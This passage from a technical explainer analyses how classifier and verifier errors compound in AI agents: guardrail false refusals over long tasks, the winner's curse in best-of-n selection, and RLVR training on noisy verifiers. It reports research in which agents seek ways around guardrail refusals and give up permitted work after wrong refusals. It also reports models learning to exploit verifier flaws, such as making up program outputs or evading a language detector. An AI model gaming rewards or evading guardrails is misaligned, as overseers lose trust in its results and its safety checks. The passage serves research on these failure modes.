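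This explanation is plausible, but Swoboda and Lauwaert could not access the data needed to check it. It fits deception better than trespassing, since "I broke into a building" counts as wrong in ETHICS. Swoboda and Lauwaert also suggest that betrayal may sometimes have been the most ethical option available. The agent may also have replaced serious harms with milder ones, as the agents steered away from killing seem to have done.

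The pattern may not be stable either. When Mujtaba and colleagues tested the artificial conscience on their ten games, it reduced deception from 142 to 98 and trespassing from 197 to 102. They didn't report results for betrayal. Researchers could test whether the labels were responsible by adding examples of white lies to the training data, retraining the classifier and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

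*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that delivers packages across a bridge. If the agent hasn't learned that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, it continues with the delivery, and it will do so every time until someone corrects it.

In this example, banning actions can stop the agent from pushing someone off the bridge, but it can't easily make the agent rescue someone, because no single step of the delivery looks wrong. Dargasz therefore treats the duty not to push people as a constraint on the agent's actions and the duty to rescue them as a separate task for the agent to learn.

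### How errors add up over many steps

Language-model agents now often work with a guardrail, a classifier that checks each action before the agent takes it. *AgentDoG2* (2026) describes one that judges a proposed action from the history of the task, without access to the action's result. Because the guardrail checks every step, even a low error rate per action can lead to at least one error in most long tasks.

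Suppose a guardrail wrongly refuses 2% of harmless actions and a task takes 50 such actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. At the Claude Code classifier's false positive rate of 0.4%, the chance is 18% for 50 actions and 55% for 200.

Claude Code keeps its false positive rate low by using two stages, as besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* explains. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower model then examines only the flagged actions. The classifier blocks a harmless action only if both stages wrongly flag it. But a harmful action gets through if either stage clears it, so adding the second stage can only increase the number of harmful actions missed.

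The chance that a classifier's misses lead to harm depends on how many harmful actions have to succeed. Suppose a classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, its misses are independent, and an agent attempts three such actions. The chance of harm is 43% if any one of them is enough to cause it, but only 0.5% if all three are needed.

However, errors in a single task are rarely independent. *StepGuard* (2026) manually analyzed 307 false positives from one guardrail and found that 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. An agent that needs such a tool is likely to encounter the same error repeatedly. Of the guardrail's 268 misses, 17.5% involved risks that developed over several steps. If each step of a plan looks harmless on its own, the guardrail may let them all through, and the 0.5% figure no longer applies.

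This kind of dependence concentrates wrong refusals in fewer tasks. Suppose the classifier's false positive rate is 11% on the 10% of tasks that involve sensitive tools, and 1% on the rest. The average is still 2%, so a 50-step task has one wrong refusal on average, as before. But the share of tasks with at least one falls from 64% to about 46%. Tasks with sensitive tools average 5.5 wrong refusals, while the others average 0.5. A developer who looked only at the 2% average would not notice that the agent is nearly useless for some users.

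In the extreme case, the guardrail either refuses every step of a task or none of them. Only 2% of tasks would then have a wrong refusal, but the agent couldn't do anything in those tasks.

Whether errors are independent also determines whether retrying helps. In *OSGuard* (2026), the guardrail explains why it blocked an action, and the agent proposes another from the same state. The task fails if the guardrail approves nothing within a fixed number of attempts. If wrong refusals were independent and occurred 2% of the time, three in a row would happen about 8 times in a million. But if the guardrail blocks the only tool that can do the job, every attempt will fail. Retries can also let a harmful action through, because the guardrail may fail to catch a reworded version.

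### How one error leads to others

A wrong refusal also changes what the agent does next. For example, if a guardrail blocks the standard way to install a program, the agent may download a script from an unfamiliar website instead. The download looks more suspicious, so the guardrail is more likely to block it too.

Suppose the false positive rate is 2% until the first wrong refusal and 10% afterwards. The chance of at least one wrong refusal in 50 steps is still 64%, but the average number rises from 1 to about 2.5. If the agent gave up at the first wrong refusal, it would lose about 19 of the 50 steps on average. An error rate measured on an agent without a guardrail would not reflect the rise to 10%, because that agent never has to look for a way around a refusal.

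How an agent responds to a refusal therefore matters a great deal. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guardrail based on formal rules instead of a learned classifier. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guardrail, 70.9% when it explained its refusals and 68.9% when it refused without explanation. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant.

Some agents give up too easily after a guardrail refuses an action. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for coding agents, reviewers found that the guardrails made the agent safer in 129 runs and had a harmful effect in 32. In 55 runs, including some of the safer ones, the agent failed to complete harmless work that it could still have done. The study concludes that the main remaining problem is getting agents to continue safely after a refusal.

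Users may switch off a classifier that keeps blocking harmless work, which also stops it from catching harmful actions. The evidence for this is indirect, because it concerns permission prompts rather than refusals by a classifier. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans that the agent asks them to approve, and that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

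## Picking the highest-scoring option when the score is wrong

A guardrail checks one action at a time, but agents and developers also use classifiers to pick the highest-scoring option from several plans, answers or programs they have generated. This favors options that the classifier overrates, so random errors don't cancel out as they can in an average of many scores.

### Why the highest score is too high

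Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the classifier's score for each is its true value plus a random error that averages zero. The plan with the largest error gets the highest score, so that score is almost always too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Economists call it the winner's curse because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

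Plans usually differ in quality too. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, and h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, a score one point above average reflects h² points of real quality and 1 − h² points of error, on average. The highest of N scores is expected to be σ × m_N above the average, where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This gives:

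true advantage of the chosen option = h² × σ × m_N

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × m_N

The value of m_N is about 1.54 for ten options and 2.51 for 100. If true values and errors each have a variance of 1, σ is 1.41 and h² is 0.5. The best of ten scores is then about 2.2 points above average, but the chosen option's true value is only 1.1 points above average, so the score overstates it by 1.1. With 100 options, the overstatement is 1.8. Adding options still improves the choice, but it also increases the overstatement.

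The curse is weaker when true values are far apart, because luck then rarely decides the winner. (Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 to some of their simulated figures for this effect, but the pattern held.)

Picking by an imperfect score captures a fraction h of the benefit of picking by a perfect one, where h is the correlation between score and true value among the options compared. In the example, this fraction is 71%. If the formula holds for Landesberg's judge, the 21% it captured implies a correlation of only about 0.2 among answers to the same prompt, well below its overall correlation of 0.47.

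### When the overstatement changes the choice

The highest-scoring option can be overrated and still be the best one available. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies this problem in randomised experiments, separates the error in that option's estimated value from regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. Regret depends only on which option someone chooses. If all the scores are equally reliable, correcting them doesn't change their order, so the choice and the regret stay the same.

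The overstatement does matter when the agent is also considering an option that wasn't scored with the others. Suppose it could follow a familiar plan known to be 1.5 points better than the average new one. The best of ten new plans scores 2.2 points above that average, but its expected value is only 1.1 points above it, so the agent should keep the familiar plan.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian methods to shrink each score towards the average, shrinking less reliable scores more. This can also change how the options rank. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Plan A scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, so its expected value is 1.0. Plan B scores 1.6 with an error variance of 0.25, so its expected value is 1.28, and B is the better choice.

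Without shrinkage, selection favours the options that the classifier scores least accurately. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) describes ten bidders for the same item, one of whom knows exactly what it is worth. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. An accurately scored plan would be chosen just as rarely over nine equally good plans with noisy scores.

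### The ceiling on accept-or-reject verifiers

Many systems use a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. Here the positive class is "correct". Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is correct, τ the verifier's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. Each sample has a chance τp of being correct and accepted, and a chance f(1 − p) of being wrong and accepted. If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that it is correct is:

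ceiling = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

This ceiling is the verifier's precision, which doesn't depend on the number of samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the chance of submitting a correct answer after N samples is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of them. The table uses a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

| Chance that a sample is correct | Samples | At least one correct answer | Correct answer submitted |
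|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 51% |
| 10% | 100 | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 15% |
| 1% | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 15% |

On the harder task, a thousand samples almost certainly include a correct answer, but the system still submits a wrong one 85% of the time. When the verifier accepts a sample, the odds that the sample is correct are multiplied by τ/f, the verifier's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate, which is 18 here. This would raise odds of 1 to 9 to 2 to 1, but the harder task starts with odds of 1 to 99, which rise only to 2 to 11.

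Real systems show the same gap. Iyengar analysed a public collection of 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of 128 mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt reached 98%, but the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stayed near 43%.

How many samples to draw and how strictly to filter them depend on the task. In a test of an agent repairing software, filtering a single attempt with a language-model verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. Filtering helped when the agent had several attempts. Iyengar's method chooses the models, sample sizes and thresholds from a small labelled pilot. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least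 2.5 points in some setting.

### Why a small trial can't predict a large one

Most verifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for accepting an answer. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a given question, the accuracy of selection depends only on this curve and on how often the generating model is right.

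With two samples, only the area under the curve matters, but with very many samples, only the slope at the origin matters. At the origin, the threshold is so strict that the verifier accepts almost nothing. The slope there replaces τ/f in the formula for the ceiling.

In a hypothetical example, two yes-or-no verifiers have the same Youden's J of 0.40 and the same area under the curve. Verifier A has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.40, while Verifier B has a sensitivity of 0.42 and a false positive rate of 0.02. The model is right 30% of the time, and the system picks at random among answers that tie for the top label.

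| Samples | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 38% | 38% |
| 10 | 46% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 46% | 90% |

A developer who tested both verifiers with two samples would see no difference. B rejects more than half of the correct answers, but that hardly matters with enough samples. The ceiling also depends on J, but only in combination with the share of samples the verifier accepts. A formula in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) implies that sampling until the verifier accepts an answer raises accuracy by J × p(1 − p) divided by that share. A accepts 52% of samples and B only 14%, so B's gain is nearly four times as large.

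Dorner and colleagues proved that nobody can tell from small trials whether accuracy will level off or approach 100% without knowing the shape of the curve near the origin. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small and a large Qwen3 model were equally good verifiers at small sample sizes but not at larger ones.

### When more candidates make the result worse

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to the ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones through repeated attempts. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's original tests, and then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

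They also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computing was free, because easy tasks usually produce an accepted program early. Later attempts therefore go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the value of a correct one, sampling is worthwhile on the easier task in the table above, where the ceiling is 67%, but harmful on the harder one, where it is 15%.

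Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the tests are more often wrong if a weaker model wrote them. Iyengar found that wrong programs are more likely to pass if a stronger model wrote them, with 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passing and 31% of GPT-4o's. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose all correct programs pass. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, about 15% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. Because the verifier's false positive rate depends on which model wrote the programs, a developer who switches to a stronger model should measure it again.

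Even when wrong answers do no extra harm, picking the highest score can become less accurate as the number of candidates grows. Dorner and colleagues proved that for answers that are simply right or wrong, this can happen only if the ROC curve is not concave, which means that some group of answers is less likely to be correct than a group with lower scores. Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong but gets the highest possible score, perhaps because it imitates a confident proof. The chance that the candidates include such an answer is 1% with ten samples, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. With more samples, the top score would rise while accuracy would eventually fall towards zero.

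Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this decline. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold standard. Its preferences trained smaller reward models, which then picked the best of n answers. The gold score of the chosen answers followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

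Here d measures how far selection moves the output from the model's usual answers, with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. Because d grows slowly, from about 1.2 at n = 10 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000, the decline may appear only after a very large increase in n. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

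Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because the winner's curse formula shows that with such noise the true value still rises with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to what they call extremal error, in which selection reaches unusual answers that the reward model was never trained to judge. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may also reward absurdly long ones. Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score.

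These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era and left open how the amount of training data limits selection. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the approach with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the number of candidates worth considering grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the gold standard is again a model, so neither study captures errors that a gold model and a smaller one might share.

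### Systems that keep every change that scores better

Some AI systems improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions, tools or code, testing each change on a set of tasks and keeping it if the score goes up. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied this with Qwen models that repeatedly proposed four new versions of their instructions. The models scored each version on the same 16 to 256 items, and the researchers measured its true accuracy on 600 others.

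After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task, which makes selection more misleading. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 8 points, and a test on 16 items has a standard error of 8 points. It has a 16% chance of scoring better than the current version, and when it does, it appears to raise accuracy by about 4 points on average.

In Hu and Tang's preregistered main experiment, the final score on the selection items exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The problem persisted with newer models. When Qwen3.5-4B started from an already good instruction, loops with 16 items showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. GEPA, a widely used tool for improving prompts, raised true accuracy on one task by 19.2 points but reported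 a gain of 38.8.

A natural remedy is a stricter acceptance rule. If the noise in each measurement is independent, the best rule for a single decision is to accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds:

−(average true effect) × (noise variance) / (variance of true effects)

Suppose the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 16 items and a standard error of 8 points, a rewrite must show a measured gain of about 13 points before we can expect it to improve accuracy. With 256 items, the standard error falls to 2 points and the required gain to 0.8 points.

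Hu and Tang tested a version of this rule that used estimates from a pilot run, a conventional significance test, and a rule that chose a winner on half the items and confirmed it on the other half. None reliably beat the simple rule of accepting anything that scored better. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule finished about 2 points lower on average and the confirmation rule about 1.6 points lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test did much worse on one task, giving up 7 points of improvement with a small model and 12 with a larger one.

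Stricter rules reject real improvements as well as false ones, and a small test set is not enough to tell them apart. The simple rule may also be stricter than it looks. If the current version won partly by luck on a reused set of items, the next rewrite has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but they did not establish how much it affected their results.

Adding data improved estimates of the gain more consistently than it improved the gain itself. Using 256 items instead of 16 raised the true gain on one task from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the small model, but made no clear difference on school mathematics. Developers can estimate a loop's true gain by scoring its first and current versions on items that the loop never uses for selection. With 64 such items, the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, and the scoring took a tenth as much testing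 as the loop normally does. An error of that size can still hide a modest gain, which would take a few hundred items to measure reliably.

### Errors that a second test repeats

Fresh items worked in these experiments because the scoring relied on known answers, so the error came from having too few items. They wouldn't correct a biased judge, such as one that gives an extra point to any answer with headings. A loop that selects on that judge's scores will produce more answers with headings, and they will get the extra point on fresh items too. Shrinking the scores doesn't help either if every reliability estimate comes from the same judge, because those estimates can't distinguish a consistent bias from real quality.

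*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a programme that uses a predictive model to place refugees in cities where they are likely to find work. In the simulation, no placement policy could do better than random assignment. Yet when the same model was used to choose placements and estimate their benefit, the estimated gain in employment was around 60%. Such an error can look convincing because published studies report similar gains, from 22% to 75%.

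Their mathematical examples show that the problem can remain even if the model is accurate on held-out data and a second model, trained on separate data, does the evaluation. Two models with the same simplifying assumptions can make the same mistakes about unusual placements, which are the ones that selection favours. A safer evaluation uses the real outcomes of people whom the programme randomly assigned to the city the policy would have chosen. The team from one of the published studies has since used real outcomes in this way to establish gains, so the policy may well have worked even though the earlier evaluation method was unreliable.

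As with the panels described earlier, extra judges help only if their mistakes differ. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, raising success by 4.8 points with 64 samples. On the mathematics set MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight available judges. Majority voting there raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by only 2.6%, and success hardly changed. In general, extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they raise f by a larger factor than τ.

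Picking the highest-scoring option at every step of an answer lets small scoring errors add up, as they do for guardrails in long tasks. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* studies verifiers that score a model's partial answers, and warns that seemingly harmless errors can build up into complete failures.

Human checks are most informative on the selected options, because selection concentrates the classifier's errors there. In the earlier example where 1% of samples are correct, the verifier mislabels 1 in 20 samples overall, but about 17 in 20 of the answers it accepts are wrong.

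## Training an agent on a classifier's verdicts

Training a model on a verifier's verdicts makes it produce more of whatever the verifier accepts, whereas using the verdicts to pick the best of several answers leaves the model unchanged. The usual training method for reasoning and coding models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it classifies the answer as "correct", the positive class, and 0 otherwise. The verdict is the whole reward, unlike in the text games described earlier, where reward shaping only adjusted the points that the game gave.

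The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

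### Why random errors scale the signal by J

If the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, a correct answer earns an average reward equal to the verifier's sensitivity, and a wrong answer earns one equal to its false positive rate. Subtracting the group's average lowers both by the same amount, so the gap between them remains sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is Youden's J.

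Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, turns this gap into J/σ. For example, a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 has a J of 0.6. If half the answers are correct, σ is 0.49, and the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong answers is 1.22. With a perfect verifier, the difference would be 2.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap in a simplified model of how the share of wrong answers, w, changes during training:

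rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong answers become rarer if J is above zero, and there is no systematic change if J is zero. If J is below zero, as with a verifier that accepts 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, training makes the model steadily worse. Learning is slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and a model that never gives a correct answer has none to reinforce.

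Rad and colleagues find that as long as J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. A J of 0.5 should roughly double the training time. Their equations imply a longer delay late in training if the verifier rejects some correct answers. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as the model improves, and dividing by a small σ strengthens the signal from the few remaining mistakes. False rejections stop σ from shrinking. Late in training, doubling the training time would divide the share of wrong answers by four with a perfect verifier, but only by two with false rejections.

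To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and added random errors to the rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But noise also lowered the accuracy the model reached in the time available. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that with J at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. They add that many developers penalise a model for drifting too far from its original version. According to the theory, training with that penalty settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training might not close the gap.

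### How much random error can training absorb?

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate wrong rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of them, so that correct answers got 0 and wrong ones got 1. With rewards flipped for 40% of the problems, J is 0.2, but the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, J is zero and the model failed to learn.

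This result is less impressive in light of another experiment in the same paper, in which Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, before the model began to reason for so long that it ran out of space. Accurate rewards raised accuracy only about 6 points higher. Most of the improvement seems to have come from bringing out skills the model already had, which requires little information about which answers are correct.

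Models without those skills are less tolerant. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions were flipped, even though the theory predicts only slower learning at that J of 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar pattern across mathematics and logic tasks. Even random rewards could help on tasks that a model already handled well, but they consistently failed on tasks it handled badly.

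Some models may also have seen the test questions before. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, was shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy on this benchmark by 21.4 points, and correct rewards by 29.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison on newly generated calculations that the model couldn't have memorised, and it improved steadily with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi still consider it an open question why random rewards help, because some models outside the Qwen family also gained.

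Tolerance also depends on which rewards are wrong together. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flipping those for single answers to have little effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found the opposite in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). They trained two models on short Python problems with three tests each, and flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model's best score fell below its best score with clean rewards.

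| What each flip changed | Loss for GLM4 9B | Loss for Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All results for every program in the group | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| One test's result for every program in the group | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| All results for one program | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| One test's result for one program | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Flipping all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average signal is 0.9 − 0.1, or 80% of the clean one, and still has the right sign. Flipping rewards for individual programs at the same rate gives the same J but disturbs groups that would otherwise have no effect. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct. Flipping the whole group leaves eight equal rewards and no signal. But if each reward has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one changes. If exactly one does, that correct program gets an advantage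 of −2.65. These errors are random and should average out, but they make each update noisier, especially once the model gets most problems right.

Most results in the table come from only one or two training runs, and the scores are based on 90 problems. The gap between the first two rows and the last two appeared in both models, but its exact size is uncertain.

### When the answer key is wrong

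A verifier that works perfectly still gives wrong rewards if its answer key contains errors. The harm depends on whether the model ever produces the wrong answer in the key. If it never does, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the labels but 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training, because the model's wrong answers rarely matched the wrong labels.

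Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys that a model is likely to match. They started from an existing dataset that used a model's own supposedly wrong answers as the key. Earlier researchers had used this dataset to argue that models can learn from entirely incorrect labels, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the labels were correct. After they removed these, training on the rest gave accuracy on MATH-500 that was 9.0 points lower than training on clean data. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format gave about the same accuracy.

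"Destructive" is a strong word for some of these results. With 10% of the labels wrong, average accuracy over the test sets fell by only 1.5 points. But real datasets can have much higher error rates. Zhu and Kang corrected 62% of the 600 examples they checked from BIRD, a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries. Training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

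### Errors the agent can learn to produce

A model can learn to cause a classifier's systematic errors but not its random ones. For example, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a task whose answer has six parts and a verifier that checks only the last. A model can earn every reward by getting the last part right and guessing the others.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested the effects of such errors under controlled conditions. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can check every answer, and added one kind of error at a time to the verifier. The table gives each model's accuracy after training. Accuracy before training was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

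| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing word A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing word B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

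The systematic false rejections did little harm because the model could avoid them by changing the format of its answers. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified.

The systematic false acceptances did much more harm. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. Almost every answer then got a reward of 1, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled.

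Words A and B had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. The models used word A at the start of otherwise normal calculations, most of which were correct. Word B appeared when the models wrote computer code. They learned to write a program for each problem and make up its output, since they couldn't run it. Training reinforced this habit until the models had almost stopped solving problems.

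To find out when a model exploits an error, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. They measured how often the untrained model used each phrase, and whether answers containing it scored above or below average on the true rewards. They call the second measure the "conditional advantage". The table shows one example of each combination of the two measures.

| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
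|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Common phrases that accompanied bad answers caused a collapse. Phrases that accompanied good answers spread along with the correct reasoning, even if they were rare at first, and accuracy then levelled off too early. Rare phrases that accompanied bad answers disappeared and did no lasting harm.

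The initial error rate doesn't show which of these will happen. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and another 10% use a shortcut that is always wrong but always accepted. If the verifier makes no other mistakes, its false positive rate is 12.5% and J is 0.875, which looks excellent. But on problems the model can't yet solve, only the shortcut earns a reward. If all the wrong answers eventually use it, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to zero, although the verifier hasn't changed.

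In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained models ended up less accurate than with the full range, particularly OLMo. When the accepted errors are all on one side of the right answer, the model learns to overestimate or underestimate, because no errors on the other side pull it back.

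To be exploitable, an error also has to occur reliably. When the verifier accepted answers with word B only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't exploit the error at all. The main results also held for a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers chose the errors, and real verifiers may have several errors that interact.

Real verifiers have produced similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a generic opening line could mislead a language-model judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted only of that line. In another study, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. But not every false acceptance is exploitable. In a third study, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward, but the share of wrong programs they accepted didn't grow over 800 steps,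 and accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

### How error rates change as the agent improves

A verifier can also become less reliable without being exploited, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check each other's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If its sensitivity were 0.95 for both models, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

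Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors that are easy to spot. Strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. They compared different models rather than one model at different stages of training, so their results only suggest what may happen during training.

Gupta and Joshi cite two studies that tracked error rates during training. In one, the model was rewarded for matching its own majority answer, and reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In the other, judges graded medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge there was no such trend, so reward accuracy doesn't always decline during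 training.

Errors can also be concentrated in the problems where the model has most to learn. Using data from Zhou and colleagues, Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. One reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and they get hard problems wrong.

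### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, they can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each reward by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5. The average reward is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as with a perfect verifier.

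In GRPO, however, this correction has no effect if it is the same for every answer in a group, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any such rescaling. Gupta and Joshi explain that the published methods therefore apply their corrections after this step. Egashira and colleagues note that one of these methods essentially changes the learning rate, which can make up for slow learning but can't identify which rewards were wrong.

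Another version of the correction needs only the false negative rate, which a developer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier wrongly rejected certain formats. With real verifiers, corrections have added about 1 to 7 points. They failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even with the true error rates, because those errors depended on the question. Nobody in the survey had tested the corrections against errors that a model can exploit.

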